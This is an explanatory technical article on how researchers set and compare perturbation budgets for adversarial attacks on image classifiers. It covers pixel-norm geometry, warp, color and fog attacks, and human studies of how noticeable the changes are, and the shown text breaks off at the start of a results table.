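# Calibrating attack strength across different kinds of adversarial image distortion

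## Attacks, budgets and why their units do not compare

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". An adversarial example is a picture altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, though a person would still label it correctly. The alteration may be faint noise over the whole picture, a slight bend in its outlines, a change of color, or a layer of artificial fog. Researchers make such pictures to test how reliable a classifier is and to compare defenses, which are ways of building classifiers that resist these alterations.

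Every such test needs a limit on how much the attacker can alter the image, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). Without one, the attacker could replace a swan with a teapot. Attacks that change an image in the same way form a family, and within a family a larger ε means a stronger attack. But ε has no common unit across families. Calibration means choosing ε for each family so that, for example, a warp, a recoloring and a fog are about equally strong. The choice depends a good deal on the definition of strength.

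### Reachable images, robust accuracy and training

Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which they rewrote in 2023, treat an attack A as a function of the image and of a list of adjustable numbers δ. The attack can reach the set

S(A, ε, x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε },

where ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a single number for the size of the whole list. An adversarial example is any member of this set that f gets wrong. The formula leaves open what δ stands for. It can be a list of changes to pixel values, or of displacements, or of the brightness of snowflakes, and ε takes its unit from that choice.

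The set is much too large to search exhaustively, so attackers approximate. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random δ inside the budget and computes how changing each entry of δ would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. It then moves δ a small step in the direction that increases the loss, returns it to the nearest allowed point if the step exceeded the budget, and repeats. Kaufmann and colleagues run 50 to 100 such steps per image for the main attacks in their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

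Robust accuracy is the share of test images x for which the classifier f is right on every image in S(A, ε, x), the set that the attack can produce within its budget. Raising ε adds images to this set and removes none, so true robust accuracy cannot rise. Researchers report an upper bound on it, since PGD may miss the worst image, and the gap is sometimes large. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, letting each color value move by up to 4 of its 255 steps. It kept 15.3 percent accuracy under plain PGD and 0.0 percent under a stronger pair of search methods at the same budget. A ResNet-50 (a standard mid-sized network) hardened against this kind of attack fell only from 38.9 to 33.8 percent. The strength of an attack therefore depends on the search as well as on ε, so comparisons of budgets have to hold the search fixed.

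That hardening was adversarial training, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes as the most reliable defense so far. At each training step, the trainer uses the current network to attack a batch of images, then updates the network on the attacked images with their correct labels. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, draw the budget at random between zero and a maximum, which improves performance against smaller distortions. They use 10 search steps in training for most attacks and 200 in testing.

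A network adversarially trained against one attack may do badly against another, so researchers also test with held-out attacks, which the defender did not use. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) write K for the set of attacks that can occur at test time and K_learner for the attacks that the defender may use in choosing a model. The held-out attacks are those in K but not in K_learner. Kaufmann and colleagues require this separation in their benchmark. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies which design choices help against perturbations unseen in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to defend against many attack types and budgets and concludes that the gains are limited.

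### What ε caps in each family

The most studied attacks add a number to each color value of each pixel. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Three norms give three budgets for changing them. An L∞ budget caps the largest single change. Attacks under it make very small changes but alter every pixel, which *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes as a drawback. An L2 budget caps the square root of the sum of squared changes. An L1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes and, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out, largely leaves their distribution over the image to the optimizer. With color values from 0 to 255, Kang and colleagues use L∞ budgets from 1 to 32, L2 budgets from 150 to 4,800 and L1 budgets from 9,562.5 to 612,000. So the units differ even among attacks that all work by adding to pixel values.

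Warping moves pixels instead of repainting them. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack in which every pixel of the new image takes its color from a slightly displaced point in the old one. The original StAdv has no hard budget. The attacker minimizes L_adv + τ·L_flow, where the first term is low when the classifier gives the wrong label, the second adds up the differences between the displacements of neighboring pixels, and τ, set to 0.05, weights the second term. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) describes total smoothness as an indirect measure and caps the displacement itself, at about one percent of the image size. Elastic, which Kang and colleagues adapted from StAdv for larger images, also caps displacement. The attacker chooses a displacement for every pixel, with horizontal and vertical components no larger than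 ε, and then blurs the displacement field so that neighboring pixels move together. Xiao and colleagues argue against judging warps by pixel distance because shifting a whole image by one pixel produces a large L2 distance, yet a person sees the same picture.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduces ReColorAdv, which applies a single function to the color of every pixel, so that all pixels of one shade of red turn into the same new shade. The attacker sets the function on a grid of points in color space and interpolates between them, and ε caps how far any grid color may move along each of the three color axes. Distance in ordinary red-green-blue coordinates is only weakly related to visible difference, whereas equal distances in the CIELUV color coordinate system look roughly equally different, so the same ε allows different changes to the image in the two systems.

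The JPEG attack converts small patches of the image into the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression stores, changes each coefficient by at most ε, and converts them back into pixels.

Fog, Snow and Gabor each add an overlay to the image. Fog generates cloud-like textures with the diamond-square algorithm from computer graphics, and optimizes the parameters that are normally drawn at random. Snow scatters flakes at random and optimizes their intensity. Gabor covers the image with noise made of small striped patches. In all three, ε limits the values passed to the renderer, not the share of the image that the overlay hides.

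The table lists the budgets that three benchmarks use for attacks with the same name. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 has much smaller images in ten classes.

| Attack | What ε caps | Kang and colleagues, ImageNet-100, lowest to highest | Kaufmann and colleagues, ImageNet, low / medium / high | Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10, top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | largest change to a color value | 1 to 32 (out of 255) | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 0.1 |
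| Elastic | displacement before smoothing | 0.25 to 16 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 | 1 |
| JPEG | change to a frequency coefficient | 0.062 to 2 | 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 | 0.2 |
| Fog | parameters of the fog texture | 128 to 8,192 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 50 |
| Snow | flake intensities | 0.0625 to 8 | 10, 15, 25 | 0.1 |
| Gabor | parameters of the noise | 6.25 to 1,600 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 10 |

The medium column, which supplies the headline scores of the 2023 benchmark, ImageNet-UA, gives L∞ a budget of 4/255, Elastic 0.25 and Snow 15. The first is a fraction of the color range, the second limits a field of displacements and the third limits a set of flake intensities. Kaufmann and colleagues list the same norm, L2, for both Elastic and Snow, but the norms apply to different variables, so the ratio of 15 to 0.25 does not measure the attacks' relative strength. Budgets may not be comparable even for attacks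 with the same name. Between the two versions of the paper, the Fog budgets shrank by a factor of hundreds or thousands while the Snow budgets grew, so copying a number from one version into the code of the other would produce a different test.

### Calibration and normalization

Since the ε values do not compare, researchers need some other quantity that every attack has. Dai and colleagues define an attack strength function as a map from each attack, at a given budget, to a positive number for its difficulty. Call it s(A, ε) and require that it rise with ε. Calibration then means picking a level t and giving each family the smallest budget that reaches it:

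ε_A(t) = min { ε : s(A, ε) ≥ t }.

The resulting budgets are still in unrelated units, but the attacks now match on s. The budgets depend only on how s orders the attacks, so replacing s with its square or logarithm and adjusting t to suit would leave them unchanged. Within a single family, ε already supplies this ordering, and Dai and colleagues accept ε itself as the strength function there. The remaining problem is matching settings across families, such as a fog with a warp. Sometimes no match exists. Kang and colleagues found that the best model trained against Fog still reached 64.7 percent accuracy at the largest Fog budget, while the best L∞-trained model fell to 12.9 percent at the largest L∞ budget. By that measure, no Fog setting in their table is as hard as the hardest L∞ setting.

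Four yardsticks can serve as s.

- Pixel distance is the average L1, L2 or L∞ distance between the attacked images and the originals.
- Perceptibility is the share of trials in which people say that an attacked image differs from the original, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured for seven types of attack; a computed distance such as LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of a neural network on the two images, can stand in for the people.
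- Recognizability is the share of attacked images that people still label correctly, and since it falls as attacks get stronger, s is one minus that share.
- Difficulty for a reference model is the error that remains when a model has trained against the very attack in question.

These yardsticks can disagree. A thick fog is obvious but may leave the dog behind it perfectly recognizable, so it would be strong by perceptibility and weak by recognizability. The first two yardsticks also depend on more than A and ε. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows, with pictures of an espresso maker, that an attack with a large budget uses it only against strong defenses. Against an undefended network, the same attack at the same ε distorts the image much less. Anyone measuring distance or visibility therefore has to fix which network is being attacked.

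Normalization leaves the budgets unchanged and instead rescales the scores, usually by dividing a model's robust accuracy on an attack by that of a reference model. Suppose a defense keeps 40 percent accuracy under one attack and 20 percent under another, while reference models trained on those attacks reach 80 and 40 percent, respectively. After division, both scores are 50 out of 100, so the second attack no longer lowers the average just because it is harder. Dai and colleagues argue for this division because if even the best available model can only guess under an attack, every defense will have low unnormalized accuracy there, regardless of its merits.

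Published benchmarks differ in how they choose attack budgets and whether they divide a defense's accuracy by that of a reference model. Kang and colleagues choose six budgets per attack by the accuracy of reference models and also divide, which yields their score UAR (Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness). Dai and colleagues take twenty evenly spaced budgets per attack and rely on the division, calling their score the competitiveness ratio. Kaufmann and colleagues fix three budget levels, check with a human study that people can still name the objects at the medium one, and report UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), a plain mean over eight attacks. If the budgets matched exactly on reference-model accuracy, division would scale every score by the same number and could not change any ranking. Without such a match, division helps, but it cannot correct for a budget so small that the attack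 does nothing. The defense and the reference model then both score near their accuracy on clean images, so the ratio is close to 100 for almost any competent network.

### When the held-out attacks are too weak

That last case is the main danger in tests of generalization. At ε = 0 robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for every model, and for small ε it stays close. A researcher who trains a network on L2 attacks and then tests it on a faint warp will see a high score and may conclude that the robustness transferred, even though the warp would have fooled few networks anyway. Kang and colleagues show this effect with a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 9,600. The network appears to defend well against warping at small Elastic budgets, but its accuracy at large ones shows that the robustness did not transfer.

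Budgets that are too large produce the opposite mistake. In the earlier paper *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately dropped the small budgets for L1, Elastic and JPEG and the large ones for L∞ and L2. The remaining results suggested that training on other attacks gives almost no protection against Elastic, although the full results show that it protects against weak Elastic attacks.

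Weak attacks can even reverse a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues scored several networks on their eight attacks twice, once with random values of δ and once with optimized ones. With random values, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2 percent accuracy and an L2-trained one 43.2 percent, so the undefended network looked more robust. With optimized values, the averages were 1.6 and 13.9 percent. The budget was the same in both tests, but too small a budget can mislead in the same way, because a test on barely altered images mostly measures clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually reduces. In the same benchmark, the ordinary network labels 76.1 percent of unaltered images correctly and the L2-trained one 56.1 percent.

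## Matching budgets by pixel distance

Most researchers measure the size of an attack by how far it moves the pixel values. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found 27 that did so. Half of the 27 followed earlier papers, a fifth assumed without evidence that the distance matches human perception, and the rest gave no reason. The outcome of calibrating attacks this way depends heavily on which distance measure researchers pick, even among attacks that only add numbers to pixels.

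### How the three norms relate

In symbols, the three norms of a list δ of d changes to color values are

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|,

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²),

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

If only one color value changes, all three sizes are equal. If every value changes by the same amount ε, the L∞ size is still ε, but the L2 size is ε√d and the L1 size is εd. Every other change falls between these extremes:

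‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so √d is about 55.4. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the common L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 8/255 × 55.4, or about 1.74. A common L2 budget is 0.5, less than a third of that. But an L2 attacker can change a single color value by the whole 0.5, about 16 times the change that the L∞ budget allows.

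For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the same L∞ budget allows an L2 change of about 12.2. An L2 budget therefore does not carry over from one image size to another. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 of the 255 steps, but each value of the larger image by a third of a step.

### Rules for pairing budgets

A researcher with an L∞ budget ε of 8/255 can use several geometric rules to choose matching L2 and L1 budgets. One rule takes the largest L2 or L1 distance that the L∞ budget allows. Another takes the distance of a typical point in the L∞ ball, the set of all changes within the budget. In d dimensions, a random point in that ball has an L2 size close to ε√(d/3) and an L1 size close to εd/2. A third rule gives the balls equal volume, which for large d requires an L2 radius of about 0.48 · ε√d and an L1 radius of about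 εd/e, where e is about 2.718.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, impose a weaker condition, that no ball lies inside another. If one did, resistance to the larger attack would guarantee resistance to the smaller one, and testing the smaller one would add nothing. For p < q the condition is

ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q.

| Rule, for an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | L2 budget | L1 budget |
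|---|---|---|
| Largest distance that the L∞ budget allows | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Distance of a typical random point | 1.00 | 48.2 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 35.5 |
| Neither ball inside the other | 0.031 to 1.74 | 0.031 to 96.4 |

The first three rules differ by a factor of two or more, and all of them give more than the customary 0.5. A linear classifier shows why geometry alone cannot settle the matter. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b and decides by its sign. An L∞ attacker can shift the score by at most ε∞‖w‖₁, and an L2 attacker by at most ε₂‖w‖₂. The two attacks are equally strong when

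ε₂ = ε∞ · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂.

If the classifier relies on a single color value, the ratio of norms is 1 and the matching L2 budget is 0.031. If it relies equally on all d color values, the ratio is √d and the matching budget is 1.74. The matching budget can therefore fall anywhere in the range that Croce and Hein's condition permits, depending on the classifier's weights.

Volume is an especially poor guide, because attackers search for the worst point in a ball rather than sampling it at random. Croce and Hein used an L1 budget of 2 and an L∞ budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the L1 ball is smaller by a factor of about 10^1,988, and most of its volume lies inside the L∞ ball. Yet when they attacked an ordinary network, none of the successful L1 changes fell inside the L∞ ball, and none of the L∞ attacks fell inside the L1 ball. The same held on their three other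 datasets.

Their condition does not guarantee distinct attacks either. On MNIST, a dataset of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they used an L2 budget of 0.3 and an L∞ budget of 0.1, so neither ball contains the other. Yet every L2 attack they found stayed within the L∞ budget.

### The budgets in work on several norms at once

The choice of radii matters most in research on unions of attacks, where a model has to resist whichever of several attacks works best on each image. Three papers from 2019 set the budgets below. For comparison, the last two columns give the largest L2 change that the L∞ budget allows and the quantity √(ε₁ε∞), which Croce and Hein used in choosing their budgets.

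| Work | Dataset | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L2 change that L∞ allows | √(ε₁ε∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh; Maini and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.73 |
| Tramèr and Boneh | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | not used | 2000/255 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 12 | 1.66 | 0.60 |
| Croce and Hein | MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

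*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives no reason for its choice of radii. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ and L1 budgets were about equally hard. A model trained only against the L∞ attack kept 71.0 percent accuracy under that attack, and a model trained only against the L1 attack kept 66.2 percent under that one.

Their theory shows that the choice of budgets can determine whether a classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. They study artificial data with one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features that each lean slightly toward it, by an amount η. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse all the weak features, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong one. No classifier can then average less than 50 percent error over the two attacks, the same as guessing. With a smaller L∞ budget of 1.5η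 and a larger L1 budget of 3, however, they construct a classifier for one setting of the same data whose error is at most 35 percent, even when the attacker can choose either attack for each input.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) likewise gives no reason for its test radii in the main text. Its best CIFAR-10 model kept 48.0 percent accuracy under L∞ attacks, 64.3 percent under L2 and 53.0 percent under L1. Accuracy against all three together was 47.0 percent, only one point lower than under L∞ alone, so at these radii the L∞ attacks almost entirely determine the union score.

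Maini and colleagues adjusted the training budgets by trial and error. Two simpler methods, one that trains on the strongest of the three attacks and one that trains on all three, tended to favor one norm over the others. To correct this, they raised the L1 training budget on MNIST from 10 to 12 and cut the L2 training budget on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to 0.3, but did not change the test budgets.

Croce and Hein took ε∞ and ε₂ from earlier work and derived ε₁. If a classifier is linear around an image and gives the same answer throughout an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, it also gives that answer on any straight line between a point in one ball and a point in the other. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the region covered by these lines has a radius of about √(ε₁ε∞). Croce and Hein chose ε₁ to make this radius slightly larger than ε₂, so that a model trained for L1 and L∞ robustness could be expected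 to resist the L2 attack too. The three budgets are therefore consistent with one another, but they are not equally hard. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's error reached at least 61.0 percent under L1, 48.9 percent under L2 and 88.6 percent under L∞.

Some of these budgets may also be too large for the task. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists pairs of MNIST digits from different classes that lie close together. One pair, a 7 and a 9, is 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 apart in L2. The image halfway between them is 9.95 from each in L1 and about 1.6 in L2, so it is within the L1 budget of 10 and the L2 budget of 2 that two of the papers use. A classifier can't give that image both labels, so it must fail on at least one of the two digits. The halfway image is outside the L∞ budget of 0.3, since some of its pixel values differ from each digit by almost 0.5.

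### Warps, colors and fog

Pixel distance works much worse for attacks that do something other than add small amounts to pixel values. Tramèr and Boneh also trained models against rotations and shifts, and they limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to 3 pixels rather than converting these limits to pixel distance.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, quantified the objection that Xiao and colleagues raised against judging warps by pixel distance. They compared two 32-by-32-pixel photographs that earlier researchers had slightly rotated and shifted with the originals. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 color values had changed, one of them by at least 0.87, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the common budget.

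Suppose a researcher matched a pixel attack to these shifts by giving it an L2 budget of 15.83, which is a typical change of 0.286 per color value. The attacker could then replace any picture whose color values have a standard deviation below 0.286 with a uniform gray square.

Matching in the other direction, by holding the warp to a small L2 budget, makes the warp too weak to be a useful test. When software shifts an image sideways by a fraction of a pixel, it usually blends each pixel with its neighbor, and the L2 distance is then exactly that fraction of the distance for a whole-pixel shift. If shifting an image by one pixel changes it by an L2 distance of 10, a budget of 0.5 allows a shift of only one twentieth of a pixel.

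The L2 distance a warp produces also depends on the picture. Shifting a clear sky by one pixel changes almost nothing, whereas shifting a pattern of black and white columns, each one pixel wide, changes every value by the maximum and produces the largest L2 distance possible for a CIFAR-10 image, 55.4. A single pixel-distance budget would therefore allow large warps of smooth pictures and almost none of detailed ones. Color and weather attacks have a similar problem, since brightening every value by just 0.1 produces a distance of about 5.5.

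### Two studies with people

The shifted photographs show that two images can look alike and be far apart. Sharif and colleagues tested whether images that are close together always look alike. They ran three online studies with a total of 399 participants, one study each for L2, L∞ and L0 (the number of changed pixels). Each participant labeled 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images at a similarly small distance that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as networks.

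In the L0 study, altering about 4 percent of the pixels in MNIST digits reduced the accuracy of people in the third group to 3 percent. Sharif and colleagues conclude that thresholds from earlier work do not guarantee similarity under any of the three norms. They add that this does not mean published adversarial examples are visible, since an attacker trying only to fool a network has no reason to choose the changes that confuse people most. The finding still matters for calibration because a budget covers every change the attacker is allowed to make.

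Sen and colleagues tested how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. They used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 268,203 color values, and ten patterns of change. Two patterns came from standard attacks on a network. The other eight changed anywhere from one color value to all of them, in scattered dots, in a rectangle or on the animal's eyes. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the pattern step by step and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

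If people judged by some pixel norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from it. They did not:

- In L1, the median distance for the panda was 1,068,581 for one of the network attacks and 8,928 for scattered dots, a ratio of about 120.
- In L2, the medians for the macaw were about 1,049 for the other network attack and 4,402 for a change that moved every color value toward the middle of its range.
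- In L∞, the medians for the cat were 35 steps for a small rectangle and 12 for a large one.

A further test rules out all pixel norms at once, because they ignore where a change occurs. A pattern that changes s color values by a steps each has norm a · s^(1/p). If a norm determined when changes become noticeable, two patterns with the same s would become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or placed on the eyes. The median threshold was 62 steps for the scattered changes and 37 for the eyes, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p-value = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶).

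Among the measures they tried, the norm with p = 3 varied least across just-noticeable images, though it still varied considerably. This ranking deserves some caution because they divided each measure's spread by the size it assigns to the whole photograph, not by its average over the just-noticeable images. Dividing this way can favor a measure that gives small numbers to all of those images. The study also covers only three photographs. Participants could return to the original at any time, so the thresholds are probably lower than for someone who sees only the altered picture.

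### What pixel distance does well

Pixel distance still has advantages that no human study or trained model can offer. It takes one subtraction and a sum, needs no raters, and gives the same answer in every laboratory. An attacker can also enforce a limit of ε exactly, by cutting off each change at ε for L∞ or by scaling all the changes down together until their L2 norm is ε. The L∞ norm also has a physical rationale, since digital sensors round off changes below a certain size. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this rationale "reasonable but arbitrary".

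The exact geometry of pixel distances also makes proofs possible. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network and proved, on 1,000 test images, that its error could not exceed 64.6 percent under any L1, L2 or L∞ change within their budgets. The best such bound for the other training methods they compared was 98.0 percent. But their network mislabeled 47.0 percent of unaltered images, compared with 23.3 percent for an ordinary network. The guarantee covers every change within the stated distances, including any warp or fog that stays within them, so those attacks don't need to be calibrated.

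## Matching budgets by what people notice

Pixel distance tracks human vision poorly, so some researchers match budgets by how noticeable the distortions are to people in studies. This method works for attacks measured in any unit, since the same person can judge a warp and a recoloring. But the results depend on how long people look, what the researchers tell them, and which network the attacker was trying to fool. Researchers also cannot use the method to compare attacks that everyone notices.

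### The just-noticeable difference

Psychologists call the smallest change that a person detects about half the time the just-noticeable difference. Sen and colleagues looked for it by letting participants strengthen a change until they saw it. Researchers can also fix several strengths in advance, show each one to many people and count how many notice. The share of "different" answers then rises with the budget along an S-shaped psychometric curve, often written as

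P(ε) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(ε).

Here F(ε) is the probability that a person really detects the change, γ is the share of "different" answers when the two images are identical, and λ is the share of obvious changes that people miss through inattention. The curve is nearly flat for very weak attacks, steep in the middle and flat again once almost everyone notices. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) uses the same kind of curve for a separate question, whether people can still name the object.

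To estimate γ, researchers mix in pairs of identical images. If λ is close to zero, the true detection rate is

F = (P − γ) / (1 − γ),

so with a γ of 4.1 percent, 39 percent "different" answers mean that people detected the change in about 36 percent of trials. If the same pool of people judged every attack, this correction makes no difference to a calibration, because it never changes which of two attacks people notice more often.

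### Seven attacks at three budgets

Laidlaw and colleagues ran such a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an attacked version of it in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds in between. They then said whether the two images were the same or different. Without the blank screen, any change would have appeared as a flicker. When the two images were identical, participants answered "different" 4.1 percent of the time.

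Five of the attacks were L∞, L2, JPEG, ReColorAdv and a version of StAdv with a hard budget. The researchers developed the other two, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA). Both can change an image in any way that keeps it within a given LPIPS distance of the original. The researchers tested each attack at three budgets, each twice the one before, on a network trained against that attack.

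The table gives each budget with the share of "different" answers. The L∞, L2 and JPEG budgets are for color values from 0 to 255. The last column gives the estimated budget at which the share would reach 30 percent, based on a straight line between the two nearest measurements, with the budget on a logarithmic scale.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large | Estimated budget for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
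| L∞ | 2 (7%) | 4 (11%) | 8 (39%) | 6.4 |
| L2 | 600 (8%) | 1,200 (12%) | 2,400 (51%) | 1,650 |
| JPEG | 0.0625 (6%) | 0.125 (16%) | 0.25 (51%) | 0.165 |
| StAdv | 0.025 (8%) | 0.05 (17%) | 0.1 (37%) | 0.078 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 (14%) | 0.06 (42%) | 0.12 (75%) | 0.045 |
| PPGD | 0.25 (7%) | 0.5 (9%) | 1 (25%) | above 1 |
| LPA | 0.25 (14%) | 0.5 (27%) | 1 (45%) | 0.56 |

Laidlaw and colleagues' small budgets are roughly equal in perceptibility, but their medium budgets range from 9 to 42 percent, even though the paper describes budgets with the same label as similarly perceptible. People noticed the medium ReColorAdv attack slightly more often than the large L∞ attack. Testing a defense at the published medium budgets therefore lets ReColorAdv make much more noticeable changes than the other attacks. The same table allows a closer match. If ReColorAdv and LPA keep their small budgets and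 the other five attacks use their medium ones, all seven fall between 9 and 17 percent.

Attacks that are about equally visible can also differ in how hard they are to resist. People noticed the medium L2 and JPEG attacks about equally often, at 12 and 16 percent, but the L2 attack succeeded on 59.0 percent of images against a network trained to resist it, and the JPEG attack on only 25.2 percent. Of the five attacks limited to one kind of change, L2 was the strongest for its visibility.

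The budgets for PPGD and LPA are in the same unit, so at a budget of 0.5 both attacks search the same set of images. Yet people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, 27 percent of the time against 9 percent. The search method therefore affects how visible an attack is as well as how often it succeeds, and a perceptibility figure holds only for the method that produced it.

Two later studies found the same thing with other attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks, all with a pixel budget of 16, on models that process both images and text. Participants flagged the most visible attack 84 percent of the time and the two least visible about 30 percent of the time. *IAP* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which change only one region of an image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, picked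 out the patched image 94.5 percent of the time for an attack called MPGD, but only 4.2 percent of the time for an attack designed to place and color its patch so that people overlook it.

The perceptibility study covered only ImageNet-100. For CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues used budgets from earlier work, such as 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2, so nobody had matched them for perceptibility.

### How precise the percentages are

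Laidlaw and colleagues report 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, or five answers per pair. Spread evenly over the 21 combinations of attack and budget, that is about 667 answers on 133 pairs for each. If all answers were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for a share P would be

±1.96 · √(P(1 − P) / n),

which for P = 30 percent and n = 667 comes to ±3.5 points. The same paper also speaks of about 1,000 answers for each budget of each attack, which would make 21,000 in all and a margin of ±2.8 points. The two figures do not fit together. The researchers have released the answers, so a count could settle the matter, and until then the smaller number is the safer one to assume.

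Either margin is too narrow, because the answers are not independent. Some attacked images are easy to spot and others almost impossible, so five answers about one pair tell a researcher less than five answers about five pairs. The usual correction multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of answers per pair and ρ is the correlation between two answers about the same pair. With m = 5, the margin of ±3.5 points grows to ±4.7 if ρ is 0.2, to ±6.0 if ρ is 0.5, and to ±7.8 if everyone agrees about every pair. Answers from the same person are also correlated, since some people say "different" more readily than others, and that widens the margin further.

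In the table, people noticed StAdv 6 points more often than L∞ at the medium budgets. The margin for that difference is ±3.7 points if answers are independent, but ±6.4 if ρ is 0.5, which would leave the order of the two attacks uncertain. The 25-point difference between ReColorAdv and StAdv is well outside the margin even if everyone agrees about every pair.

An error in the percentage of "different" answers shifts the matching budget more where the curve is flatter. Between L∞ budgets of 4 and 8, the share of "different" answers rises by 28 points, so an error of 3.5 points shifts the matching budget by only about 9 percent. Between 2 and 4, the share rises by only 4 points. When the share is 11 percent, the margin of error is ±2.4 points even if the answers are independent, and an error of that size in this range shifts the budget by a factor of about 1.5. The match is therefore least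 precise for faint attacks, the ones researchers most often want to compare.

Using more pairs would help more than asking more people about each one. Collecting one answer for each of 667 different pairs would remove the correlation within pairs without taking more of people's time. Small studies have much wider margins of error. In the comparison of four attacks with a pixel budget of 16, ten people judged ten images per attack, so a share of 30 percent has a margin of about ±9 points before any correction.

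### Testing whether an attack is imperceptible

The share of "different" answers gives no cutoff below which an attack counts as invisible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose one for attacks that have no pixel budget and instead recolor or redraw parts of an image. Let R be a person's rating of an image, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". An attack is imperceptible within a tolerance Δ if the average ratings of attacked images x′ and unaltered images x satisfy

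|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test with Δ set at 0.2. The test assumes that the gap is larger than Δ in one direction or the other, and the attack passes only if the data rule out both possibilities.

To get that number, they took the ratings from their first three experiments and drew 50 participants at random, 50 million times for each attack. In the most variable case, the average rating of the unaltered images ranged from 0.748 to 1.114, up to about 0.19 away from its overall mean. So 0.2 is roughly how far the average moves when different people do the rating. It doesn't measure how large a gap would matter to a viewer.

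Participants first had to pass a color vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 passed all the checks and finished. Each rated 50 unaltered and 50 attacked images, one at a time, along with six attention checks. The images were drawn at random from a larger set, so people did not normally see an attacked image next to its original. Across six attacks, 346 people gave usable ratings.

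The first three attacks in the table alter colors, and the other three use diffusion models, which are image generators. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack fooled its target. The last column is the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated as modified.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap | Flagged by GPT-4o |
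|---|---|---|---|---|---|
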